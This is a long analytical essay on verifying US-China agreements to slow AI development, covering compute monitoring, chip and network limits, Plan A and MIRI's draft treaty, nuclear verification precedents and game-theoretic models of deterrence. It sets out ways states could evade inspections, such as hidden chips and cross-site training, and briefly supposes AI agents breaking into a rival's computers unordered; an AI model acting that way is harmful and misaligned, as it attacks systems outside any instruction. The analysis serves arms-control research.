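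The inspectors need computers on which to repeat the work. Scher and Thiergart want both sides to trust that these computers won't leak the code and data, which may be among the country's most valuable secrets. They call this a tall order. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design on MIRI's website, tries to make it easier by separating the collection of evidence from its evaluation. Taps on the network record the traffic between chips, and inspectors evaluate the records on computers with no outside connection. Each side can secure for itself the small, simple devices that control what information gets out, so the two countries don't have to trust the same powerful chips.

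Inspectors could also make a large training run impractical by limiting the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, letting 128 chips communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside world. The chips could still answer customers, since text takes up little space, but training a model across several groups would require them to keep exchanging large updates. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, a full update is two terabytes, which would take 23 days to send at one megabyte a second, and training requires thousands of updates.

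Scher and Thiergart think operators could introduce such limits with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code. A state could respond with training methods that exchange updates less often or compress them. The limits also don't stop a group from training a smaller model by itself. At the table's speed, 128 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months.

Security features on AI chips could give inspectors the most detailed view of what the chips do. In one design, a secure processor beside each chip saves snapshots of the chip's memory, which inspectors compare with the declared work, and a protective case destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. It would still be hard to decide whose hardware to trust, because China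 and the United States each have reason to suspect hidden flaws in chips designed by the other.

### Matching test results to a model

Some agreements would let countries develop models that pass certain tests. A country could cheat by submitting a safe model for testing and using a different one, so inspectors would need to confirm that the model in use is the one that was tested. They could compare digital fingerprints of the models' weights. Some Nvidia chips can also run a model in a protected area that executes only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's secrets.

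Simple versions of this are nearly ready, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Even if inspectors were certain they had the right model, a good result would not prove the model safe.

A state that wanted to cheat would target whichever of these steps it was most likely to get past. Baker and colleagues conclude that a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest step, except that a state might combine small violations at several steps. Highly secure chips would therefore achieve little if a country could hide thousands of other chips in a warehouse.

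### How long the preparation would take

AI verification is a young field. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* traces it to a paper published a month before GPT-3's release in 2020, whereas nuclear inspectors have had decades to refine their methods. The main proposals give quite different impressions of how soon AI verification could work.

| Source | What countries could do at once | What needs preparation | Scale it aims to cover |
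|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Use whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Devices on or near chips, which states could probably evade until research makes substantial progress | Thousands of advanced chips working for months |
| Harack and colleagues | Verify agreements to pool resources | Rules for computing in data centres, which they expect to be verifiable after five years of serious effort | Small data centres as well as large ones |
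| Scher and Thiergart | Inspect data centres and count chips | Most other methods, which need years of research | Possibly sites with 5,000 chips or fewer |
| Astral Codex Ten, on Plan A | Trace existing chips | Monitoring technology, in one to two years | Nearly all AI chips |

The estimates differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about access. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors with physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't finished. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume a worst case in which training across many sites works almost as well as training at one, algorithms improve rapidly, and inspectors must check even military and intelligence work without exposing its secrets. Governments could start verifying sooner if they tolerated more intrusion, but that brings security risks.

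For an agreement to take effect in 2029, work on the technology would have to start by 2028 if the Plan A estimate is right, and should have begun in 2024 if the technology takes five years. A long preparation also gives a state time to hide chips, because it would know from the negotiations that inspectors were coming.

The scale matters as much as the date. At the speed used above, 5,000 H100s working for three months would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 20 times the threshold for banning training in MIRI's draft and 2,000 times its threshold for monitoring. Methods that reliably detect violations of the size Baker and colleagues have in mind could therefore miss many violations of the draft. Baker and colleagues note that network taps and on-chip features might also cover smaller uses.

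### What makes the checks less effective over time

Suppose better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given capability every eight months. After five years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that took 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. A country could then obey the original limit and still build something far more capable than negotiators had intended. Negotiators could lower the limit as algorithms improved, but inspectors would have to check smaller and smaller groups of chips. Astral Codex Ten expects this kind of agreement to become impossible once a university-sized computer can train a dangerous AI.

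Developers find better algorithms partly through small experiments, which compute checks are likely to miss. Under MIRI's thresholds, a laboratory with 16 H100s could complete a run of just under 10²² FLOP every two weeks, or 26 a year, without approval or monitoring, and 99 other laboratories could do the same. Each experiment might be harmless, but developers could learn from them together how to train a much better model. Inspectors would have to rely on researchers talking about their work, since the chips would be doing nothing forbidden.

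Chips bought to serve customers are also a problem, because companies can quickly switch them to research. A company that uses 5% of its chips for research can increase its research computing tenfold by switching over another 45%. This might take days, while building the same capacity would take years. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, the researcher Tom Davidson criticises Plan A for piling up "dry tinder", computing power that countries could quickly redirect to research if the agreement collapsed.

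One of Plan A's authors replies in the post that the plan expands computing power on purpose. A secret project can learn new algorithms from everyone else but can't copy their chips, so restricting algorithms while the legal fleet grows leaves it further behind. The author accepts that a version that mainly limited chips would be easier to enforce. Which version is better depends on which failure is more likely, because a large legal fleet helps if the agreement survives and one side cheats, but makes the resulting race faster if the agreement breaks down. Gan adds that growth in computing power gives each side less time to respond to cheating during a pause.

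The distinction between training and serving customers is also becoming less useful. After pretraining, developers often train a model by having it attempt many problems. This uses chips in much the same way as answering customers, so a network limit that allows one may allow the other. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that future agreements may have to cover this later training and the everyday use of models, as well as pretraining.

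### Plan A and MIRI's draft agreement

Two detailed designs use these methods for different purposes. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, recommends that governments follow Plan A, which would slow AI development but continue it under joint control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, proposes halting development.

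| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Deal in 2029, pause from 2035 to 2040 | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades |
| Location of chips | Licensed data centres that the other country can audit | Monitored sites, with at most 16 H100-equivalents in any other place |
| Training | Below a capability ceiling that both countries raise together | Free below 10²² FLOP, monitored from there to 10²⁴, banned above |
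| Research | Open to the other side | Banned if it advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification |
| Control | The United States and China, with other countries having little say | An executive council, initially the United States and China |

In Plan A, the two governments first take joint control of new chips. They tell designers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and factories such as TSMC and China's SMIC, to supply only licensed customers. Each government sends auditors to check. The governments then trace existing chips and move them to data centres called "whitesites". Companies still train and sell models there, while monitoring devices show each government what the other's chips are doing. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

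Under the plan, the pause begins when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. Researchers then use these systems to study alignment before anyone builds superintelligence. The pause is meant to be temporary, because agreements between rivals tend to break down. Astral Codex Ten cites the limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons, which lasted for decades until Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the last treaty expired in 2026. According to the plan's calculations, a secret project with the remaining 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

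That calculation depends on when the agreement begins. *Additional research for Plan A* considers secret projects much more worrying if the deal comes after AI can automate programming, because the cheaters would start with better tools. It considers the outlook good if the deal begins a year before that point, and better if it begins earlier.

Astral Codex Ten gives more detail on how Plan A would catch a cheating country than on how it would punish one. A country that caught the other cheating could presumably resume its own development. Joint control of the supply chain might also let it withhold new chips from the cheater, though each country would keep the factories on its own territory. Both threats would be serious if the cheater had only a small stock of hidden chips, because the other country could immediately use its much larger legal stock.

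MIRI's draft is stricter because MIRI considers catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods (*Summary*, 2026). The draft would ban even new models that take no more compute to train than some already in use, such as DeepSeek's R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). People could keep using existing models.

Under the draft, intelligence agencies and police would look for chips using sales records, power data, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the monitored chips until engineers developed reliable monitoring devices. Scher and colleagues therefore believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but they warn that progress in AI could make it less effective.

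The limit of 16 chips leaves a smaller margin than it appears to, because many sites can train a model together. The limit may seem extreme, since a single site of that size would need 2,000 years to repeat one of the largest training runs of 2025. But a hundred such sites working together would reach the ban threshold in about two weeks if they lost no speed in coordinating, though in practice they would lose some.

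The research ban is harder to enforce than the limit on chips, because inspectors can count chips but a new algorithm may exist only in a few researchers' heads. Scher and colleagues combine legal prohibitions with several kinds of verification, and try to keep the ban narrow. A government could still cheat by letting its researchers work on theory and small experiments, then waiting for the agreement to fail. The ban probably slows open research a great deal and secret state research much less.

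Scher and colleagues at MIRI want almost every country to join the halt. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next competitor might catch up in a couple of years if China stopped too. Astral Codex Ten, by contrast, considers other countries' participation a nice gesture that Plan A doesn't strictly need. Including almost every country is safer if the halt may last decades, because countries that are far behind today would have much longer to catch up.

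The draft would offer reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure, and use economic sanctions if stronger incentives were needed. It predicts that a coalition led by the United States and China would be able to suppress dangerous projects elsewhere. Sanctions would be a weaker threat against either of those two countries. As in Plan A, the main penalty for either of them would probably be that the other resumed racing.

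### Where the United States and China stand

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI, but are far from an agreement of this kind. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose next exchange was due by November, according to Reuters. China's statement, reported by The Express Tribune, called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel could help if, for example, one country's AI agents broke into the other's computers and their developers needed to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. The channel does not by itself require either country to declare its chips or admit inspectors.

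The American government has spoken against slowing down. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, says "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Days after the September announcement, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. The White House Accord, which he signed the same day, sets no limit on speed.

The evidence about China's view is older and less direct. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that the Chinese government had retreated from stricter safety proposals, amid domestic arguments that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security. They saw a similar retreat in the US Congress, where technology lobbyists had warned that strict rules would give America's advantage to China. If both governments avoid rules mainly because they fear falling behind, verification could make those rules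 more acceptable to them.

According to Astral Codex Ten, China could plausibly accept Plan A because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. The agreement would be a larger concession for the United States, which is ahead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their own draft the United States would give up its lead, and that the political will for this does not yet exist.

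A crisis could quickly make governments more willing to cooperate. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban missile crisis, after which the United States and the Soviet Union began to cooperate on limiting nuclear weapons. But engineers would still need years to build and test monitoring equipment. If governments waited for a crisis before starting that work, they would have to choose between highly intrusive inspections and an agreement they could barely check.

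Meanwhile, the two governments could make agreements that need no new equipment to verify. Harack and colleagues find that countries can already verify agreements to pool resources for a shared project and, within political limits, agreements to share knowledge of AI risks. Neither would slow the race directly, but a joint project to build and attack prototype monitoring devices would let American and Chinese engineers learn together which ones a state could defeat.

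## How much monitoring deters a secret advance

No inspection system will catch every violation, so governments negotiating an agreement have to decide how good the checks must be. Monitoring can deter cheating even when detection is far from certain, as long as the expected loss from cheating exceeds the expected gain.

Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* quotes a definition of effective verification that Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, gave at Senate hearings on the INF Treaty. Under that 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Nitze called verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Deterrence therefore requires early detection, a rival willing to respond, and a response that takes away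 the gain.

Nitze's definition allows for small failures, and the INF Treaty had some. In 1990, the United States learned that three Eastern European countries had 72 undeclared Soviet SS-23 missiles, a type that the treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate. But the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 other missiles, and 72 more could hardly have changed the balance of power. An AI agreement can likewise tolerate some hidden chips, provided that nobody could use them to gain a decisive advantage before the other side responded.

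### How nuclear inspectors define "in time"

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that states are not using them to build bombs. Its standard agreement with a state aims for "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material (quoted in Larrimore, 2012, *Timely Detection Under the State-level Concept*). A significant quantity is roughly enough for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. How quickly inspectors need to detect a diversion depends on how long the state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts.

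| Material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Compounds of these, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months |

According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, inspectors should aim to detect a diversion of nuclear material in about the time a state would need to convert it for use in a bomb. Estimates of that time assume that the state has already built the plants it needs and has made and tested the bomb's other parts.

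The official goal for metal is looser than this. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion within a month, although the state could finish converting the metal in 7 to 10 days. A review presented by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) concludes that diverted metal cannot be detected in time.

Inspectors may still have some chance of arriving in time. If they visited on fixed dates a month apart, a state could divert the metal the day after a visit and finish before the next one. If they came at random times, averaging one visit a month, they would have a 28% chance of arriving within ten days. Whether that is enough to deter the state depends on how much it wants a bomb and what would happen to it if the inspectors found out.

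The IAEA's record does not show how quickly inspectors must detect a diversion to deter one. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, finds little evidence that the agency has ever prevented a diversion in time. But a state deterred by fear of detection leaves no evidence that it was deterred. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, reported wide disagreement among experts and noted that many member states cared more about assurance that no material was missing than about deterrence.

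### The one-year breakout time in the Iran deal

The 2015 agreement with Iran quantified this idea as breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it decided to. It excludes the time needed to build the bomb. Iran's breakout time was two to three months before the negotiations, and the deal extended it to about twelve, according to the Arms Control Association (2021). *What Is the Iran Nuclear Deal?* explains that a year would give other governments time to respond.

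The negotiators gained these months mainly by shrinking the programme. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) lists the limits. Iran could keep 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, down from 12,000, and run 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, down from 19,000 of various types. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, having previously reached nearly 20%.

Inspectors therefore did not have to find a violation within weeks. An AI agreement could give inspectors more time in the same way, by limiting the chips a state could use for a secret advance.

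### The four payoffs in Gan's game

Gan uses a game to calculate how much monitoring an AI agreement would need. Two states, a leader and a follower, consider a pause in which both stop capability research but continue safety research. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower accepts, both pay for it, and each then chooses whether to keep to the pause or secretly advance. If only one advances, the other can restart its own programme if it finds out within the response window. Otherwise, the secret advance succeeds.

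The follower's response window is its catch-up time, about 12 months at the start, minus any time the leader needs to restart. Gan also assumes a 12-month window for a secret advance by the leader.

Each state values survival at 1 and full control over what happens after the race at 4. If both pause or both race, each can expect half of the control. If one advances unanswered, it gets full control. The probability of a catastrophe that destroys everything is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both race. Developing AI reduces a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

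| Outcome for one state | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances and its rival does not respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and get 1.0.

### The least monitoring that deters and the most that both will pay for

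A state that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time, because the rival restarts and both then race. It gets 2.5 if it keeps to the pause. Cheating risks a loss of 1.5 for a gain of 0.7, so it stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%.

To find out how much monitoring this takes, Gan assumes that monitoring of intensity m produces findings at a constant average rate of m per month. The chance that a secret advance goes unnoticed for a whole window of w months is e^(−mw). Monitoring deters if

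m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

Gan calls 0.383 the breakout temptation. It rises with the payoff from successful cheating and falls with the payoff from cooperation. With a 12-month window, m has to be at least 0.0319. At that minimum, inspectors would take 31 months on average to notice a secret advance, but they would still have a 32% chance of noticing it within the window.

The states also have to be willing to accept the monitoring. Before monitoring, cooperation is worth 1.5 more to each state than racing. Monitoring lowers each state's payoff by 27m, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. At the start of the pause, the necessary monitoring lowers each state's payoff by 0.86, which still leaves cooperation worth 1.64, compared with 1.0 for racing.

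An agreement is therefore possible, but monitoring does not guarantee it. If each state expects the other to race, both still race, as in an assurance game.

### Most secret advances would still succeed

At the threshold, a 32% chance of detection makes a state with these payoffs indifferent between cheating and complying. If the state cheats anyway, it succeeds 68% of the time, so its rival has little protection.

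The rival could ask for monitoring that protects it better. The table shows what each state would have to pay to keep the success rate of a secret advance at or below different levels, using Gan's numbers and a 12-month window.

| Chance that a secret advance succeeds | Cost of monitoring to each state |
|---|---|
| 68% | 0.86 |
| 50% | 1.56 |
| 25% | 3.12 |
| 10% | 5.18 |

Each state gains only 1.5 from cooperating, and the monitoring needed to hold the success rate to 50% costs slightly more than that. Holding it to 10% would be worthwhile only if the unit cost of monitoring fell by about 70%.

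A state might cheat anyway because it wants control more than its rival realised. Suppose one state values control at 6 instead of 4. Cooperation is then worth 3.4 to it, and a successful secret advance is worth 4.8. If monitoring has a 32% chance of catching it, cheating is worth about 3.8, so it cheats. Deterring this state would take a 44% chance of detection. A government could also cheat because it overestimates its ability to hide, or a military agency could run a project without the political leadership's knowledge.

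Katzke and Futerman are therefore right that imperfect verification between states could be good enough for deterrence, as long as each side has judged the other's motives correctly. Negotiators who are unsure of those motives need a margin above the threshold, which can only be modest by Gan's numbers. If both states spent their entire gain on monitoring, the chance of detection within 12 months would rise from 32% to 49%.

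### Why the agreement weakens although nobody cheats

During the pause, both states keep adding chips to serve customers and do safety research. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that, because of diminishing returns, this doubles the speed of research only every year. The gap in capability stays the same, since neither side is advancing, but a state that starts cheating later has more chips to cheat with.

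After 24 months, a secret programme would have 16 times the original computing power and could do its own research four times as fast. The follower's catch-up time would fall by only about half, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader, which extra chips do not speed up in the model.

| Months into the pause | Follower's response window | Cost of the monitoring needed | What cooperation is worth after paying |
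|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

As the window shrinks, inspectors have less time to reach the same 32% chance of detection, so monitoring must intensify. At month 18.9, the window is 6.89 months and the required monitoring costs exactly what each state gains from cooperating. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both states would rather race than pay for it.

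A fixed deadline for detecting violations becomes inadequate for the same reason. Suppose negotiators require detection within a year, which fits the window at the start. If the follower begins a secret advance at month 12 and inspectors detect it ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they detected the advance.

The Iran deal would have weakened in a similar way. Its limits on centrifuges were due to loosen after ten years, and Iran planned a much larger programme once the restrictions expired after 15. According to The Iran Primer's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Iran's breakout time could then have fallen to days or weeks without Iran breaking any rule. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* argues that a state able to produce bomb material faster than inspectors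 can notice effectively already has nuclear weapons capability.

Long pauses are also the most useful ones, which creates a difficulty for an AI agreement. In Gan's simulation, a mutual pause of 12 months cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 27%, a 24-month pause cuts it to 7%, and a 36-month pause to 2.3%. But if the first state to finish does not end the danger from the other state's AI, the chance of catastrophe is still 79% with a 24-month pause.

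Gan's dates are for a planned pause of 36 months, and a shorter one might avoid the problem. Once the window has shrunk to 6.89 months, a cheating follower can't catch up before the leader restarts on schedule if the pause has no more than that long left to run. With the same payoffs, that would be true of any pause of up to about 26 months. A 24-month pause would therefore achieve most of the reduction in risk without reaching the point where monitoring costs too much. Plan A's five-year pause is more than twice as long.

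### What moves the date

The 18.9-month date depends heavily on Gan's assumptions. The table shows the effect of changing one of them. The middle column gives the shortest catch-up time at which both states would still accept an agreement.

| Change | Catch-up time needed | Last month at which an agreement is possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
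| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never possible |
| The leader takes one month to restart | 7.9 months | 14.8 |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 8.9 months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 6.9 months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | 6.9 months | Never possible |
| The leader would get 55% of the control in a race | 8.9 months | 10.8 |
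| Both do the same safety research | 5.4 months | 25.5 |

Halving the cost of monitoring has the largest effect. The agreement then lasts until month 31.8, when a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the pause ended. This strengthens the case for developing monitoring equipment before the negotiations, since the cost of inspections can determine whether there is an agreement.

The agreement lasts about four months less for each month the leader needs to restart. If the leader needed more than about five months, no agreement would be possible even at the start. A government might easily take that long if it had to confirm the evidence, consult allies and reassemble research teams. It could restart faster by keeping staff and plans ready, but its rival might mistake this for a secret advance.

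How much monitoring is needed also depends heavily on the growth of computing power. If the agreement froze the number of chips as well as capabilities, the window would not shrink. Plan A deliberately expands computing power, so its monitoring would have to become more effective over the course of the pause.

#### Near-equal rivals

Rivals with similar computing power have less time to respond to each other. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader and copies nothing closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring a secret advance therefore takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which costs more than the two states gain from cooperating. If monitoring cost half as much, the states could at least begin an agreement.

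The United States and China may be closer in research speed than the leader and follower in Gan's main example, where the follower's own research is only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's computing power would allow. According to ChinaTalk, top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs, so Chinese labs have about 6% as much as the American ones. If Chinese labs use their chips equally well, their research speed is closest to a case in which Gan finds a starting window of 9.1 months and an agreement that lasts only until month 8. This comparison is rough because the estimate covers leading companies, not everything their governments could use.

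If the two states are equally capable, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating state ahead. Gan then asks how large that lead must be to be decisive. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement is possible. If it takes 12 months of progress, an agreement lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes 18, until month 22.8.

The leader might cheat too, and its response window could also shrink as it added chips. If the leader needs 12 months of full-speed progress for a decisive advantage, the date in the main example moves from month 18.9 to 12.4.

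#### Matched safety research

An agreement can last longer if it requires both states to do the same safety research and inspectors verify that they do. In the simulation, matching the follower's safety research to the leader's cuts the risk left after a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%.

Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game, where the chance of catastrophe when both states pause falls from 10% to 6.8%. The payoff from cooperation rises from 2.5 to 2.6 while the payoff from cheating stays the same, so cheating becomes less tempting. The states are then willing to pay more for monitoring, which makes an agreement possible until month 25.5. The benefit remains if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

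This is an attractive term for an agreement because it reduces the danger directly and makes cheating less tempting. But inspectors would have to tell safety research from capability research, which is difficult even for evaluators inside a company.

### When the threat to restart is not credible

All of this assumes that a state will restart if it discovers cheating. In the main example it will, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. Racing gives each side an even chance of control, which would otherwise go to the cheater.

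With the other numbers unchanged, racing is worth less than waiting once the chance of catastrophe in a race exceeds 53%. A state that discovers cheating would then rather let its rival win than join a race that would probably kill everyone. The rival can foresee this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Game theorists call this situation chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

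In Gan's simulation, a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, but the game uses 40% to represent how governments might see the danger. At 80%, racing is worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 = −0.2, and waiting is worth more unless the rival's advance is certain to end in catastrophe. The leader's threat to restart is therefore not credible when the pause begins.

The threat to race in response becomes credible after 6.1 months, because safety research during the pause makes a later race less dangerous. By month 10.4, the response window has shrunk too much for monitoring to be worthwhile. An agreement at this level of risk is therefore possible for only about four months, and only after both states have paused for six months without effective deterrence.

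Gan also considers a less dangerous scenario, in which full-speed development by the leader has a 25% chance of causing catastrophe instead of 75%, and a race between the two states has a 28% chance. The threat to restart is then credible from the first day, but the states gain less by avoiding a race, so they will pay less for monitoring. An agreement is possible for only the first few days, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

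A state could respond with something short of a full race, such as withholding chips from the cheat, imposing sanctions or resuming development at a limited pace. Such a response could be credible even when a race is too dangerous, but it deters only if it leaves the cheat worse off than under the agreement. In the example, it would have to push the cheat's expected payoff below 2.5.

Responses to violations have often been weak in nuclear arms control. In a Deep Cuts working paper, Ifft calls them probably the weakest part of verification, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) advises negotiators to ask before signing a treaty whether they have remedies that could reverse the damage from a violation in time.

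Iran shows how hard monitoring can be. Under International Atomic Energy Agency rules, inspectors should check highly enriched uranium every month, according to The Insider's *Иран отказался обсуждать с МАГАТЭ возвращение инспекторов, пока США угрожают новыми ударами*. They have not been able to verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms since June 2025. This stock contains more than ten significant quantities, and Iran could turn it into bomb parts within weeks if it had all the necessary plants.

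Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the UN nuclear agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years. Inspectors still had no access to the key sites in November, even though the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran again in February. Governments know that Iran is blocking inspectors, but neither diplomacy nor force has restored access.

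Companies under the same government are easier to deter because a regulator can punish cheating without anyone restarting a race. Suppose a company had the payoffs in Gan's game, and a regulator would impose an additional penalty of 1.5 if it caught the company cheating. The company would then get −0.5 instead of 1.0 when caught, and the chance of detection needed to deter it would fall from 32% to 19%. The penalty would still help deter cheating if it came years after the response window had closed, unless the company had become too powerful for its government to punish.

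### What the model leaves out

Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, so the payoffs are only illustrative. The monitoring cost of 27, which determines how long the agreement lasts, is also illustrative and does not correspond to any known price for inspections. The prediction that the window shrinks as computing power grows is more reliable than any of the dates, because it assumes only that a cheat with more chips advances faster and that the number of chips keeps growing during the pause.

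The length of the window also depends on what makes a secret advance decisive. Gan assumes the follower wins its prize by overtaking the paused leader. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day and goes unanswered for 36 months still loses the race to the final level of capability. The leader restarts on schedule and gets there first, in month 39.6, because it has far more computing power. The follower's temporary lead is worth 3.2 only if the follower can use it while it lasts, for example to disable the leader's data centres. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat.

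Gan also assumes that the follower's secret programme can use its normal research computing. Under an agreement with declared and inspected chips, it would have to rely mostly on hidden ones. By Gan's simple formula for catch-up time, a follower six months behind that can use only a tenth of its research computing needs about 20 months to catch up instead of 12. Deterrence requires 40% less monitoring with a 20-month window than with a 12-month one. Counting chips can therefore make an agreement last longer even if inspectors never find the hidden ones, because it limits how fast a secret programme can advance.

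Gan's model covers a single decision at each review, so it omits two effects of repeated decisions. Repetition could make cheating less attractive, as it does in the model by Abraham and colleagues. But if both sides knew that the agreement would become too expensive at month 19, each would have less reason to keep to it at month 18.

A state could also cheat in small steps, which Gan's model excludes because its states either pause or advance at full speed. Hafemeister records that when the Senate considered the START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in 1992, Secretary of State James Baker added to Nitze's definition a requirement that verification reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. Small AI experiments that compute checks miss could form such a pattern, and a rival might not consider any single one worth ending the agreement over.

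Finally, the game has only two players, and it assumes inspectors never report cheating that didn't happen. A third country that kept racing would make the pause less valuable to both players and might eventually overtake them. False findings could lead a state to restart when nobody had cheated, so more frequent reports don't always make the agreement safer.

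## How monitoring can make a race more dangerous

Monitoring has drawbacks besides its cost. A developer can use the same observations that reveal cheating to learn how close its rival is and where that rival is vulnerable, and some of those observations will be wrong.

### When knowing a rival's position reduces caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which better information makes developers less careful. Each team, which can be a company or a state, has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, it succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise causes a disaster.

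Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill usually decides the race, but when µ is low, a team can often win by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three settings. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows every team's. The table applies their formulas to several cases.

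| Teams | µ | Enmity | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows only its own capability | Risk if all know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first row, two teams that know nothing each expect to win half the time. A team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning by only about 5 percentage points, and it makes the victories it would have had anyway more dangerous. It gains nothing overall, so both teams choose full safety.

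A team that knows only its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability, so weaker teams take more risks than stronger ones. If the two teams' capabilities are 1.8 and 1.7, the stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.9, and the risk of disaster is 10%.

If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead. With a lead of 0.1, its safety level can be no higher than 0.1, or the follower could overtake it by taking a bigger risk. The same two strong teams now face a 90% risk. When the teams are far apart, knowing each other's capabilities lowers the risk. If their capabilities are 1.2 and 0.2, the risk is 40% when each knows only its own capability and zero when each knows both, because the leader can see that it has time to be careful.

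More information about rivals therefore makes some races safer and others more dangerous. In the third row of the table, where enmity is moderate and skimping on safety is an effective way to win, full information is safer than private information. With five teams, as in the last row, the two are almost equally safe.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. The two players are states, and the one with the higher score usually wins. How often it wins depends on m, the decisiveness of the race. If two states are level and one cuts its safety by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 52.5% when m is 1, and to 65% when m is 6. Armstrong and colleagues in effect assumed that m was infinite.

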